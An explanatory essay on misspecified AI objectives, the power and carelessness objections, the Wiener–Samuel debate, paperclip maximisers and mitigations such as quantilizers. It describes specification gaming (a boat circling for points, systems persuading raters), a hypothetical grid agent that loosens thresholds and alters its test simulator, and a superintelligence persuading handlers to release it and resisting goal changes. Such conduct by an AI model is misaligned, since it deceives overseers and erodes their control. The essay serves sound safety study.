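# Can a badly specified goal make a capable AI system dangerous, and why would anyone give it the power?

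## The argument, the objection, and an example

An artificial intelligence (AI) system has a misspecified objective when its goal differs from what its designers or users want, usually because the goal leaves something out. A central argument in AI safety is that a system that pursues such a goal very effectively can damage whatever the goal omits, and can hurt people without being hostile to them. The common objection is that a bad goal harms nobody until someone gives the system control over things that matter, and that sensible people would refuse to do so.

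### Goals with something missing

A system's *objective* is whatever people have built, trained or told it to achieve, often a score to make as high as possible. Complete objectives are hard to write because ordinary instructions rely on many assumptions that nobody states. A manager who asks a colleague to clear the backlog by Friday does not add that forging the paperwork is forbidden. The colleague already knows that, but a score includes only what someone put into it. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can in practice translate a developer's intent perfectly into a formal objective, so some misspecification is inevitable. Disagreement between people makes the task harder, but according to the Singapore AI Safety Institute's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), a set of research priorities for AI safety, small errors can produce unacceptable results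 even when the system serves one person whose preferences are fixed and well defined.

Designers therefore rely on a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what they care about, such as clicks for satisfaction. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, model this with two functions over outcomes, a true reward that expresses what the designer prefers and a proxy reward that only approximates it. The system maximises the proxy. Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence*, their review of arguments for catastrophic risk, describe a well-known small case from a boat-racing video game. The designers wanted the boat to win but rewarded it for in-game points, and the trained system steered in circles, collecting points indefinitely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which people rated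 AI systems' answers. The systems learned to persuade their raters more often, but their answers were not correct any more often.

An *optimiser* is a system that searches among possible actions for those that score best on its objective. In *Of myths and moonshine*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell (2014) wrote that with such a system "you get exactly what you ask for, not what you want." He argued that if the objective mentions only some of the variables that affect the outcome, the optimiser will often push the others to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the solution may be very bad for them.

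Changing a variable that the score leaves out carries no penalty. If changing it raises the score even slightly, a capable search will make the change, and will keep making such changes until something other than the objective stops it. A weak search may never find these trades, so the argument concerns capable systems in particular. It does not require the system to be malicious. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) likewise argue in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* that dangerous behaviour can follow from a poorly specified objective in a system that is neither conscious nor hostile.

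There is some reason for the "often" in Russell's claim. *Dangerous optimisation includes variance minimisation*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, accepts that the claim is likely to hold when maximising a variable drives it to unusual values, but notes that it might not when the variable only has to reach some plausible level. This is the difference between an *open-ended goal*, where more is always better, and a *bounded goal*, which has a stated amount, deadline or stopping point. The paperclip thought experiment, in which a machine turns ever more of the world into paperclips, relies on an open-ended goal, whereas "Make 500 paperclips by Tuesday" seems bounded.

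### Two objections

A system with a badly specified goal can do damage only if it has *access*, meaning what people have allowed it to read, change, spend or order. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* distinguishes the channels through which a system can affect the world, such as an internet connection, from its permissions, such as authority to make payments. It treats the importance of whatever the system is connected to as a separate factor. Access is also separate from intelligence. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that identical models can carry different risks, because one may run in an isolated test environment while another operates tools and informs consequential decisions.

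According to *the power objection*, a badly specified goal is harmless unless someone gives the system wide control, and nobody sensible would. Jessica Dai makes the first half of this objection in *The Artificiality of Alignment*. Dai argues that the warning that AI might kill everyone if it becomes too powerful leaves out several other conditions, including "if we decide to give AI systems direct access to resources" such as the power grid or computing capacity. Every such scenario, according to Dai, requires people to have chosen to hand responsibility to an algorithm. Someone can accept this and still expect people to make that choice. Dai does not share the objection's confidence that they won't, and complains that excited talk about what AI can do encourages people to rely on it for exactly the decisions they ought to keep.

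*The carelessness objection* is that people able to build a very capable AI system would not omit obvious safeguards. Bales and colleagues find this reasonable in principle but doubt that making systems safe is easy in practice. In the objection's favour, humans create these systems and so control their form, regulators can keep dangerous ones off the market, and even a company that cares only about profit has reason to invest in safety, because a catastrophe would be bad for business. However, designers can only rule out behaviour they foresee, and competition between companies or governments may leave them less time to look for problems. A system might also appear safe during development and behave differently once in use.

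These objections matter because they change what the risk depends on, and part of their appeal is that neither requires anyone to write a perfect objective. If harm requires power that someone must grant, the danger depends on human decisions as well as on the machine, and a society could reduce it by limiting access. That would protect people less if a capable system could obtain access that nobody meant it to have. The carelessness objection similarly makes the risk depend more on whether testing finds the missing term before anyone relies on the system.

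### A delivery planner

A hypothetical parcel depot has 20 drivers, who each deliver 8 parcels an hour. A planning program schedules each day's shifts, with the objective of maximizing the number of parcels delivered. The owner also wants the drivers to stay awake at the wheel, but the objective doesn't account for fatigue.

If *N* drivers each work *h* hours, the score is 8 × *N* × *h*. Twenty drivers on 8-hour shifts deliver 1,280 parcels. The same drivers on 14-hour shifts deliver 2,240, which is 75 per cent more, so the planner ranks the longer shifts higher. It would rank 24-hour shifts higher still, at 3,840 parcels. Shift length is one of Russell's unmentioned variables, and only something outside the score will limit it.

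Tired drivers slow down, so the parcel count does reflect tiredness a little. But the 14-hour roster still scores higher than the 8-hour one as long as drivers average more than about 4.6 parcels an hour over the whole shift, a little over half their normal rate. Exhaustion affects the score only through lost parcels, so a driver's crash on the way home after the last delivery doesn't lower that day's score.

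The obvious repair is to ask for less. Let the score count parcels up to 1,280 and ignore any beyond that. The planner now gains nothing by moving from 8-hour to 14-hour shifts, and the pressure towards exhaustion has gone. The exhausting plans are still available, though. At 8 parcels an hour, 1,280 parcels take 160 hours of driving, and the score is indifferent to how the depot divides them:

- 20 drivers on 8-hour shifts
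- 16 drivers on 10-hour shifts
- 10 drivers on 16-hour shifts

All of these score 1,280, and so does the old roster of 20 drivers on 14-hour shifts, because surplus parcels don't affect the score. The cap alone therefore does not exclude the harmful plan, and which plan the depot gets depends on how the program breaks ties. The program might choose whichever roster it lists first, or the objective might include a second, sensible-looking term, such as a small penalty for each van that leaves the depot. With that penalty, 10 drivers on 16-hour shifts score higher than 20 drivers on 8-hour shifts.

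A more direct repair is to account for the drivers' welfare in the problem itself. The textbook section *4.8 Optimization* uses delivery scheduling to contrast hard constraints with soft ones, which penalize an outcome but still allow it. A penalty on long shifts would make the planner weigh tiredness against parcels, and someone would have to decide how much each counts. A hard limit of 8 hours is blunter but better here. Together with the target of 1,280, it leaves exactly one acceptable roster, in which all 20 drivers work 8-hour shifts.

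But the repair works because somebody thought of tiredness. If the same program also controlled the routes and the cap were removed, it could raise the parcel count within an 8-hour day by leaving no time for lunch. The owner could then add a rule about lunch. Marklund and colleagues grant that designers can typically patch an objective against any particular failure once they have identified it, but they worry that there are too many possible failures to list in advance.

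If the planner only advises, a manager sees the 14-hour shifts in the proposed roster and crosses them out. The fault in the objective remains but does no harm. If the planner instead sends the same shifts straight to the drivers' phones, the drivers work 14 hours. This second arrangement is *delegation*, letting a system decide or act without a person approving each step. A system that takes a series of actions towards a goal in this way, rather than only answering questions, is an *agent*.

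Combining the two differences gives four cases.

| | Uncapped goal: as many parcels as possible | Capped goal: 1,280 parcels |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow access:** the planner advises and the manager sets the shifts | The planner proposes very long shifts every day, and the manager has to refuse every day | The planner may propose a harmless roster or an exhausting one, and the manager has to notice which |
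| **Wide access:** the planner sets the shifts | Drivers receive very long shifts unless something outside the objective stops it | Drivers receive whichever tied roster the program selects, possibly a safe one for months |

The power objection is an argument for limiting the system's access, and the appeal to modest goals is an argument for capping its goal. People who doubt the danger say nobody would build a system with both wide access and an uncapped goal.

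The categories in the table are less distinct than they look. An adviser has influence over anyone who relies on its advice, as Sienicki and Sienicki point out about systems that produce only text. If a manager quickly approves fifty rosters on a screen that shows the parcel total but not the hours, the planner's access is narrow only in name. Capping the goal can also make an advisory system's faults harder to notice. A manager would notice at once if an uncapped planner demanded 14-hour shifts every morning, but a capped one may propose sensible rosters for long enough that the manager stops checking.

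### Local harm and catastrophe

At worst, this planner could plausibly cause crashes that kill a few drivers or bystanders. Somebody would then notice, the owner would change the roster, and the harm would stop. Bales and colleagues call pedestrian deaths caused by self-driving cars tragic, but they reserve "catastrophe" for globally devastating harm or for threats to human existence, autonomy or potential. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, describe catastrophes as having devastating consequences for vast numbers of people, and count as existential only those from which humanity could not recover.

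A faulty score at the depot would not lead to those outcomes by itself. Sienicki and Sienicki ask for separate evidence that the harm spreads, that people fail to interrupt it, and, for the existential claim, that survivors could not recover. At the depot, the harm would be stopped early because there are only 20 drivers, the roster is visible, and the owner can overrule the program within hours.

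Marklund and colleagues imagine a highly capable coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid. Its proxy goal is based on the number of power outages and whether the code passes periodic simulation tests. Most outages on this grid are protective shutdowns, which happen when a sensor reading crosses a safety threshold. The agent therefore reduces outages by loosening the thresholds, then alters the simulator to keep passing the tests. Both measures look excellent while the risk of a catastrophic blackout grows. An agent that acted at random would be unlikely to do much damage, because it would struggle to get a code change accepted. They say that most known examples of systems exploiting a faulty reward are benign, and they use the hypothetical grid to illustrate how a competent system could do more harm.

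It also begins with a utility company giving the agent free access to its code, and the power objection is that a sensible company would not do this. The Singapore AI Safety Institute recognises two ways in which people could lose control of advanced systems: they may cede it passively, or the systems may actively undermine it. The second way involves *instrumental goals*, such as getting money or staying switched on, which a system pursues because they help with some other goal. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three requirements for the severe scenarios. A system must have the capabilities to undermine human control and a propensity to use them, and people must deploy it where it has, "or can gain", the access to cause harm. The depot planner can only fill in a roster, so it cannot gain that access. For a system that can write software, spend money and persuade people, the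 power objection depends on whether the system can gain access it was not given.

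## 1960: Wiener's warning and Samuel's reply

In an early version of the argument, the machine does not gain access for itself. Norbert Wiener, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, an article in *Science*, Wiener (1960) rejected the assumptions that nothing can come out of a machine that people did not put into it, and that people can therefore interrupt it or change its policy whenever they like. His main argument needs only the second assumption to be false.

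### Too fast to understand

Wiener's best evidence was a checkers program that Arthur Samuel had written at IBM. *God and Golem, Inc.*, a book Wiener finished in 1963, explains how such a program learns. At each turn it scores every legal move by combining features of the game, such as how many squares the player commands, how freely the pieces can move and how many pieces are left. In Wiener's illustration, the programmer gives these features starting weights of 9, 4 and 4. After a run of games, the program works out which weights would have favoured the positions that led to wins, and it might switch to 10, 3 and 2.

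Suppose one move gains a unit of command and another gains three units of mobility. Under the first weights they score 9 and 12, so the program chooses the mobility move. Under the second they score 10 and 9, so it chooses the command move. The programmer wrote the rule for changing the weights but did not choose the new ones, and may be surprised by how the program now plays. Wiener reported that after 10 to 20 hours of play these programs could beat their programmers. Samuel was by his own account no checkers expert, and with a little more instruction and practice he could beat the program again.

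Wiener thought people could probably understand any such machine they built eventually, but that this might take years or even generations, and the machine would have finished its task long before then. He compared this to a driver who reacts and stops the car only after it has hit a wall.

This is why the ability to stop a machine isn't enough. Wiener compares the problem to locomotor ataxia, a condition in which a patient's muscles and motor nerves may work well but the brain gets no information about the position of the limbs. The patient falls over despite being strong enough to stand.

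Wiener gives no formula, but the condition for keeping control is easy to write down. Let *H* be the time between the machine's first wrong step and the point at which nobody can repair the damage. People need some time *N* to notice that something is happening, *U* to work out that they ought to stop it, and *S* to stop it. They have effective control only if

*N* + *U* + *S* < *H*

An off switch shortens *S* but doesn't change the other two delays. Making the machine faster shortens *H*, and letting it develop its own strategy lengthens *U*, because nobody has seen the strategy before. Engineers may make both changes just to help the machine do its job better.

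### The war game, the factory and the broom

Wiener thought it quite likely that someone would use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Nobody could train such a machine on real nuclear wars, because enough of them to learn from would probably have wiped out humanity. The machine would have to train on a war game, which needs rules for deciding who has won. If those rules differ from what the country wants, the machine may find a policy that wins under the rules but sacrifices everything the country cares about, including its survival. In *God and Golem*, Wiener adds that the machine will spare its own side only if somebody has written survival into the definition of victory.

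His second example is a bottle factory programmed to maximize productivity. It makes an enormous stock of bottles that nobody will buy, and the owner goes bankrupt before learning that he should have stopped production six months earlier. The third is the fable of the sorcerer's apprentice, who enchants a broom to fetch water, cannot remember the spell that stops it, and nearly drowns before the sorcerer comes home. Wiener remarks that if the boy had needed to look up the spell in his master's library, he might have drowned before finding it.

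In each case a person gives the machine control at the start. The generals connect the machine to the weapons, the owner lets the program run production, and the apprentice enchants the broom. None of the machines acquires more control or resists anyone. The power objection is therefore right about how the harm begins. But people who make it tend to imagine someone granting power in a single, obviously dangerous decision, and an owner who automates a bottle factory would hardly see it that way.

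The examples don't illustrate Wiener's argument equally well. Six months is enough time to check a warehouse, so the factory owner's trouble is mostly neglect. The apprentice knows he should stop the broom but lacks the means, which is the opposite of the ataxia patient's problem. Only the war machine combines a wrong score with very fast action and irreversible damage. Its goal doesn't have to be open-ended, since a war game ends when somebody wins. It is also the machine that sensible people would have the strongest reason to leave unconnected.

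Wiener concludes that if people use a machine they cannot effectively interfere with once it has started, they had better be sure they have given it the purpose they really want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it." Someone who holds the power objection can reply that people shouldn't start such a machine.

### What Samuel's answer leaves standing

Samuel disagreed in a reply in *Science* that September. In the extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, he argues that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that apart from the occasional malfunction "nothing comes out which has not been put in." Pessimists Archive's *The Original AI Doomer* includes the words "Wiener to the contrary" in the same sentence. Samuel wrote that any intentions a machine seems to have are either the programmer's own or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" under rules the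 programmer specified.

Even if all of this is true, the factory owner still goes bankrupt. The program has no will, and its aim of making as many bottles as possible is exactly the one its owner gave it. In the war game, sacrificing the country's cities would be a subsidiary intention derived from the instruction to win. Samuel's phrase "subsidiary intention" is close to what AI safety researchers now call an instrumental goal, and it also covers aims that no programmer had in mind, as long as they follow from ones that somebody specified.

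Part of the disagreement is about what "put in" means. Wiener grants in *God and Golem* that someone who writes a checkers program has in a sense put all its later moves into it, much as the axioms of geometry contain the theorems. But he points out that if Samuel had explicitly foreseen all of the program's habits, he should have had no difficulty beating it.

Samuel's explanation of why the machine beat him tends to support Wiener. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a *Fortune* magazine feature, reports that Samuel credited the machine's memory, accuracy and speed, which let it carry out in a few seconds a "detailed but unimaginative analysis" that would take a person years. Samuel meant this to make the machine sound less impressive. But if a person needs years to repeat a few seconds of the machine's work, nobody can check that work in full before the machine acts on it.

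Burck also reports a better argument from Samuel, who thought that teaching a machine to be intelligent takes a higher order of understanding than the intelligence it imitates. People would therefore have to understand more as machines improved, and would stay in control. If that were right, it would answer Wiener, whose own condition for safety was that understanding should keep pace with performance. But the checkers program fits this argument poorly, because Samuel knew a great deal about programming and not much about checkers, and the program still came to play better than he did.

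Samuel's reply is a fair objection to some of what Wiener wrote. Wiener compared intelligent machines to a clever Greek slave who comes to dominate a duller Roman master, and warned that the machine rule foreseen by the Victorian novelist Samuel Butler was coming nearer. Those passages suggest a machine with purposes of its own, and nothing about the checkers program supports that.

Two decades later Samuel (1981), in draft comments on a much earlier paper of Wiener's, accused Wiener of developing an "almost paranoid obsession" with the dangers of automation, and thought events had shown his fears to be largely unjustified. Samuel preferred the earlier paper, in which Wiener had said that the danger of machines came from "our own stupidities and shortcomings" and not from an independent will. The two men were therefore closer in their views of what machines are than Samuel's tone suggests.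 As for events, no government is known to have let a learning machine decide on a nuclear launch, which counts in favour of the power objection but does little to show that such a machine would have been safe.

### Why people might hand over the decision

Wiener accepted the first half of the power objection outright. In a February 1964 interview, *Machines Smarter Than Men?*, U.S. News & World Report asked him whether machines could declare war and doom all mankind. "If we let them," he answered. He added that they obviously wouldn't do it unless people created a setup that allowed them to.

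He was much less confident that people would refuse. He told the magazine that the danger was "essentially intellectual laziness" from people who worshipped gadgets and wanted to leave everything to "Tin Mike". Asked whether people were using computers intelligently, he said that they were in 10 per cent of cases, but that they often used the machine "to buy intelligence that isn't there."

*God and Golem* adds a less obvious motive, the wish to avoid responsibility for a terrible decision. Wiener mentions that some members of a firing squad are given blank cartridges, and expects that the official who pushes the button in an atomic war will ease his conscience in a similar way. This motive is a more serious problem for the power objection than laziness is. The objection assumes that people become more reluctant to delegate as the stakes rise, but someone who fears blame has more reason to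 delegate a grave decision than a trivial one.

Wiener had little evidence that any of this was happening. He told U.S. News & World Report that he would be very surprised if nobody was considering learning machines for the nuclear decision, because the idea was current. In the book he says only that he knows of nothing to contradict the assumption that Russia or the United States was toying with the idea. He also had no measurements of how closely people supervise machines that act for them, which researchers have since made for AI agents. Some people were enthusiastic about delegation, including Samuel. In *Artificial Intelligence: A Frontier of Automation* (1962), he denied that AI was a threat to man and described it as an attempt to deal with problems that "should, in all justice, be delegated to machines".

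An early form of the carelessness objection appeared in the same years. Burck describes a warning in *Science* from David Johnson of the University of Washington and the psychologist Arthur Kobler that computers encouraged people to escape responsibility, and that military systems would react too quickly for the people nominally making the judgments. Some computer specialists complained that this assumed computer owners were "vastly stupid". Burck thought the warning was one-sided but worth heeding, and added that a company that abdicated its judgment to a machine would be easily beaten by smarter rivals. That is plausible for the bottle factory, where the owner pays for the mistake. Competition offers less protection when the mistake harms outsiders, and none when no rivals are left to profit from it.

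Wiener also told engineers who trusted in failsafes that these devices were useful but nowhere near sufficient. A failsafe makes a breakdown harmless, for instance by ensuring that a failing pump empties itself instead of exploding, but somebody has to recognise the danger before designing the failsafe. He wanted people to stay inside the process, comparing intermediate results with what they had hoped for and turning back if necessary. He wrote that he would very much hate to ride on the first trial of an automatically controlled car that had no handle for taking over. For nuclear weapons, he wanted machines that would show people what would happen if they pushed the button under various circumstances, and when not to push it.

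By 1972 there was firmer evidence that governments relied on programs they could not explain. In *On the Impact of the Computer on Society*, Joseph Weizenbaum (1972), a computer scientist at MIT, cited Wiener's article when discussing programs that selected targets in Vietnam and ran war games at the Pentagon. He called such programs "enormous patchworks of programming techniques". Someone who doubted the output of a good chemistry program could dispute the chemical theory behind it, but these programs had no such theory. Rosenberg (1980), in *Incomprehensible Computer Systems*, an MIT thesis, quotes Weizenbaum's conclusion that responsibility had "altogether evaporated", because no human being any longer answered for the machine's output. Choosing targets is a much smaller decision than starting a nuclear war, but it is still a decision about whom to kill, and officials had let programs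 of this kind take part in it.

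## Would a limit on the goal remove the danger? 2003 to 2016 and after

Wiener's bottle factory bankrupted its owner because its program set no limit on how many bottles to make. Some forty years later, the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom described a far more capable machine with the same kind of goal. The obvious fix in both cases is to tell the machine how many to make.

### The paperclip maximiser

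In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) imagined a superintelligence whose top goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It turns first the whole Earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. Some people credit the idea to the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose March 2003 mailing-list message described an AI devoted to making infinitely many paperclips.

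The scenario assumes a superintelligence, which Bostrom defines as an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including science and social skills. Neither the chess computer Deep Blue nor a corporation qualifies. Bostrom expects the machine to gain power through better planning and technologies it invents, so the scenario does not assume that anyone gives it control of the world's factories. He thinks that even a system on an isolated computer with only a text interface might persuade its handlers to release it. The scenario therefore takes for granted that the machine would gain power, which the power objection denies. It also assumes that the machine has a single, open-ended goal and resists any attempt to change it.

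Bostrom's story doesn't require anyone to want the paperclips. He supposes that "a well-meaning team of programmers" makes a big mistake in designing the goal system, though he doesn't describe the mistake. He argues that an artificial mind need not have anything like human motives, so its designers' choice of a first goal matters enormously. The same paper still recommends building superintelligence as soon as possible, with great care, partly because it could protect people from other dangers such as advanced nanotechnology.

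Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, put the general claim more carefully, arguing that a system's intelligence places almost no limit, in principle, on which final goal it could have. He added that it would be easier to build an AI that maximises paperclips, or counts the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, than one with human-like values. This is less obvious than it sounds, because a programmer would still have to define a paperclip and decide whether a microscopic one counts. Bostrom also noted that his general claim is about what is logically possible, and that giving a superintelligence a particular goal might be hard in practice.

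### A million and no more

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom considered an AI whose goal is to make a million paperclips. In a passage quoted in the philosopher John Danaher's summary of the chapter for IEET, a technology-ethics institute, he argues that a sensible AI "would never assign exactly zero probability" to having failed, because its evidence comes through senses that could be wrong. It would therefore keep making paperclips in case it had fallen short, or build a huge computer to look for obscure ways it might have failed. *Superintelligence 12*, the notes for an online reading group on the book, applies the same reasoning to a goal of ten paperclips, so the size of the number makes no difference.

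The argument is easier to judge with numbers. Let success be worth 1 and failure 0, so that the system's score is the probability that it ends up with a million paperclips. It has finished its production run and puts that probability at 0.999. The missing 0.001 is the chance that it miscounted and fell short. A recount would catch nine such shortfalls in ten, and the system would then make the missing clips, so the recount raises the probability of success to

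0.999 + (0.9 × 0.001) = 0.9999

That is a gain of 0.0009. A second, equally good recount gains 0.00009, and a third gains 0.000009. All possible recounts together can't gain more than 0.001, but each gains something, and this objective includes no penalty for recounting. If the tenth recount requires a warehouse full of scanners and the twentieth requires a city's electricity supply, a system that maximises only the probability of success will still recount rather than stop.

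The capped delivery planner's rosters tied only because each was certain to reach the target. Once success is uncertain, the plan most likely to reach the target scores highest, so a cap on the quantity doesn't limit the effort that goes into making success more certain.

A penalty for effort gives the system a reason to stop recounting. If each recount carries a penalty of 0.0001 on the same scale, the first is worth making because it gains 0.0009. The second gains only 0.00009, so the system stops at 0.9999. People stop for much the same reason, because a fourth recount of the paperclips would take time from other things they have to do. But the penalty has to cover the right things. If it covers only the machine's own electricity, the system can avoid it by using somebody else's.

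Risk can also deter the system from doing more, even when effort carries no penalty. At 0.999, it can gain at most another 0.001, so stopping is better than any plan with more than a one in a thousand chance of ruining the existing pile. Seizing a city's power supply could easily provoke people into destroying the machine and its paperclips. This seems a good answer to the usual version of the story, at least if people could still defeat the system. It's a weaker answer if the system could check its paperclips without attracting attention, or if nobody could resist it.

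Another repair is a deadline. If the system must make a million paperclips by five o'clock on Friday, and nothing after that affects its score, it gains nothing by recounting on Saturday. It still has reason to spend Friday afternoon on checks, but it can build only so much in an afternoon. *Superintelligence 12* similarly suggests that short time horizons, and goals that need few resources, make long infrastructure projects less worthwhile than simply doing the job.

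A system told to make the paperclips "as soon as possible" has no deadline, so it could make them and then check them forever. The AI researcher Yann LeCun's later remark that a robot's motive ends once it has delivered the coffee is true only if delivery leaves nothing more to do for the goal. A standing order for a million paperclips every year discourages reckless checking, which would endanger next year's production, but it also gives the system future production to protect. A deadline limits only what the system has reason to do, and doesn't undo what the system started before the deadline.

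### Good enough

The remaining fix is to let the system accept a good enough result. Danaher considers an AI that needs only a 95 per cent chance of having succeeded. Economists call this *satisficing*, a term from Herbert Simon, who argued that people mostly take an answer that will do rather than look for the best one.

A satisficer at 0.999 has passed its threshold and can stop, which removes the endless recounting. But it still has to choose a plan, and a harmful plan can also meet the threshold. Suppose its search could turn up 1,000 plans that reach 95 per cent. In 999 of them it runs an ordinary paperclip factory, and in the other it takes over the region's steel supply, which makes success all but certain. A maximiser picks the steel plan because it scores highest. A satisficer takes the first acceptable plan it finds. If the search order is unrelated to harm, it has a one in a thousand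 chance of taking the steel plan. If the search begins with the most drastic plans, the chance is much higher.

Danaher reports that Bostrom answers the 95 per cent threshold by saying that nothing guarantees the AI would reach it in a way people would find natural. That is true, but it is a weaker argument than the one about certainty, since it shows only that harm is possible. Danaher did not know what to make of the exchange. He felt that Bostrom entertains so many possibilities in answering his critics that it is hard to say what standard of likelihood they should meet.

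The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California described a more specific worry about satisficers in *New paper* (2015), its announcement of a paper by its researcher Jessica Taylor. The worry is that a satisficer might build a maximiser, because maximising is a very effective way to pass a threshold. The satisficer's modest standard would then offer no protection.

### Choosing at random from the better plans

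Taylor's proposal, the *quantilizer*, replaces the satisficer's unspecified choice with a random one. It starts from ordinary plans, such as those a person might try, each weighted by how likely a person is to choose it. It ranks them by the objective, keeps the best fraction *q*, and picks one at random according to the weights. A 0.01-quantilizer picks from the top 1 per cent.

The safety guarantee takes two steps. First, throwing away the other plans can make any surviving plan at most 1/*q* times as likely as it was before. If a person would choose a plan with probability *D*, the quantilizer chooses it with probability no greater than *D*/*q*. Second, expected harm is each plan's harm multiplied by its probability, added up over all the plans. If no probability grows by more than a factor of 1/*q*, and harm is never negative, the total can't grow by more than that factor either:

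expected harm of the quantilizer ≤ (1/*q*) × expected harm of an ordinary plan

If one of a million equally likely plans is catastrophic, picking a plan at random carries a one in a million risk of catastrophe. In the worst case, the catastrophic plan also scores very well, so it always remains after the low-scoring plans are removed.

| Fraction kept (*q*) | Plans left to draw from | Greatest chance of the catastrophe |
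|---|---|---|
| 1 (plain imitation) | 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 0.1 | 100,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| 0.01 | 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 0.000001 (the single best plan) | 1 | Certain |

Taylor also proved that no other method gives a better guarantee of this kind. If nobody knows where the hidden harm lies, any method that concentrates more heavily on some plan does worse when that plan carries all the harm. Quantilizing also addresses the worry about building a maximiser, because a quantilizer will rarely hand a problem to one if people hardly ever do. That protection was probably stronger in 2015, when people less often handed problems to powerful optimisers.

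### What the guarantee needs

This protection depends on the ordinary plans being fairly safe to begin with. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares them to a large heap of apples with one rotten one. A random apple is very likely fine, even if nobody has inspected it. The paper leaves open where a trusted heap would come from. At the parcel depot, the natural heap is the firm's past rosters. If one in a hundred of those rosters exhausted the drivers, and those same rosters delivered the most parcels, a 0.01-quantilizer would choose an exhausting roster every time. The bound still holds, but it gives no protection here, because a hundred times a one-in-a-hundred chance is a certainty.

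The guarantee also requires that the effects the objective leaves out be mostly harms. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, showed what happens if they can also be large benefits. Suppose that five of ten equally likely plans do 100 units of unscored harm and the other five do 100 units of unscored good. The average unscored effect is zero, but if the five harmful plans score highest, a quantilizer that keeps the top half will always choose one of them. Carey proved that when unscored effects can be arbitrarily good or bad, only plain imitation has any guarantee. In *When to use quantilization*, a post from the same year, he thought this assumption fit a fully general autonomous task, where an action can have complicated consequences far into the future. He left open whether some narrower but still important tasks would satisfy Taylor's assumption.

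Quantilizers also do badly in repeated games, according to MIRI. Suppose a disaster requires three particular steps in a row, and a person would take each of them one time in a hundred. The person would then take all three one time in a million. But if each step is also the best-scoring 1 per cent of the options available at the time, a 0.01-quantilizer that chooses step by step is certain to take all three. Choosing among complete three-step plans would keep the risk at one in ten thousand. But it's much harder to lay out complete plans in advance for an agent that works for days and reacts to events.

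Even where the guarantee holds, it limits the probability of an unusual success as much as that of an unusual disaster. If one ordinary plan in a billion would cure a cancer, a 0.01-quantilizer chooses such a plan at most one time in ten million. People who want an AI system to do what no person has managed need the sort of plan that this method makes unlikely. The LessWrong forum's reference entry, *Quantilization*, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a practical design.

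Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks, each with a deliberately faulty score. In one, a car in a valley should reach the finish line quickly, but the score rewards it for being far to the right. In another, a one-legged hopping robot should stay up and travel forwards, but the score measures how far it leans. The third is a pinball game where a player can earn endless points by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as cheating. He gave the quantilizers between 380 and 3,835 recordings of people playing each game, and compared them with programs trained to maximise the faulty score and programs that only imitated the players.

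The maximisers exploited the fault in all three tasks. The car parked on the right-hand hill and the robot leaned forward until it fell over. The quantilizers did better than the maximisers every time. A 0.01-quantilizer also clearly beat imitation with the hopping robot, but in the other two games the quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation. The pinball result is awkward because pinball was the only task that met the conditions for the guarantee. These are small games, and Carey's programs only approximated a true quantilizer. Still, the results suggest that much of the safety comes from copying people and that the extra optimisation doesn't always help.

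### Later limits on effort, time and ambition

Google DeepMind's safety researchers argue in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that weaker optimisation sacrifices too much performance, because it restricts all of an agent's planning and execution, including where nothing is wrong.

Some researchers were more favourable to limits on time. In ordinary training, developers reward a system for a final result, which strengthens the earlier steps that led to it. An agent that writes tests for software and then writes the software can therefore learn to write easy tests. "Myopic" training gives a step no credit for anything beyond a fixed horizon. In the version that Farquhar and colleagues studied in 2025, an overseer's approval of each step replaces that later reward. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* reports that this can avoid multi-step cheating by language-model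 agents, including in the software-testing case. The method depends on the overseer recognising a bad step. It also differs from a deadline in the goal, because it limits what the training encourages and not what someone later asks the system to do.

Another proposal is to make AI systems averse to risk. In a discussion published by Forethought, a research organisation, a proponent of the idea calls it similar in spirit to quantilizers but different in a few important ways. Risk aversion in the usual economic sense means that each extra unit is worth less than the one before. If a system values paperclips by the square root of their number, 100 paperclips for certain are worth 10 to it, while a one in five chance of 1,000 is worth only about 6.3. It would take the certain 100, whereas a system that simply counted paperclips would gamble. Risk aversion could therefore make a modest, secure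 outcome more attractive than a risky attempt to gain control. It does not help with the recounting problem, where the only outcomes are success and failure, so there is no larger gain to value less.

### Would anyone build a maximiser?

Many critics think all these repairs address a machine that nobody would make. One participant in the *Superintelligence 12* discussion argued that a sensibly designed mind would not combine all its aims into a single score, and asked everyone to "drop the paperclip maximizers already". Another thought that nobody would pay the electricity bill for a machine that never finished optimising. A third replied that human minds are messy because natural selection shaped them, and that a designer starting from scratch has no particular reason to copy that messiness.

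In 2014 all of them were guessing, but a decade later the critics could point to real systems. AI Frontiers' *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025) argues that large language models do not appear to be maximisers of any kind. They learned mostly by imitating human writing, and in conversation they have vaguely human-like goals. It is hard to imagine one fetching some paperclips for a user and then using up the world's resources to recount them.

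A language model also understands instructions that someone would have to spell out for a simpler program. Another participant in 2014 suggested the goal of making ten paperclips and then doing nothing, without killing anyone or otherwise disturbing the world. Current models can interpret that sentence, which no program could do at the time. Bostrom had already granted that an AI might well understand what its programmers meant, but argued that if its final goal was something else, their meaning would matter to it only as a means. So the critics' argument holds only if training has produced a system that aims at what the instruction means as well as understanding it.

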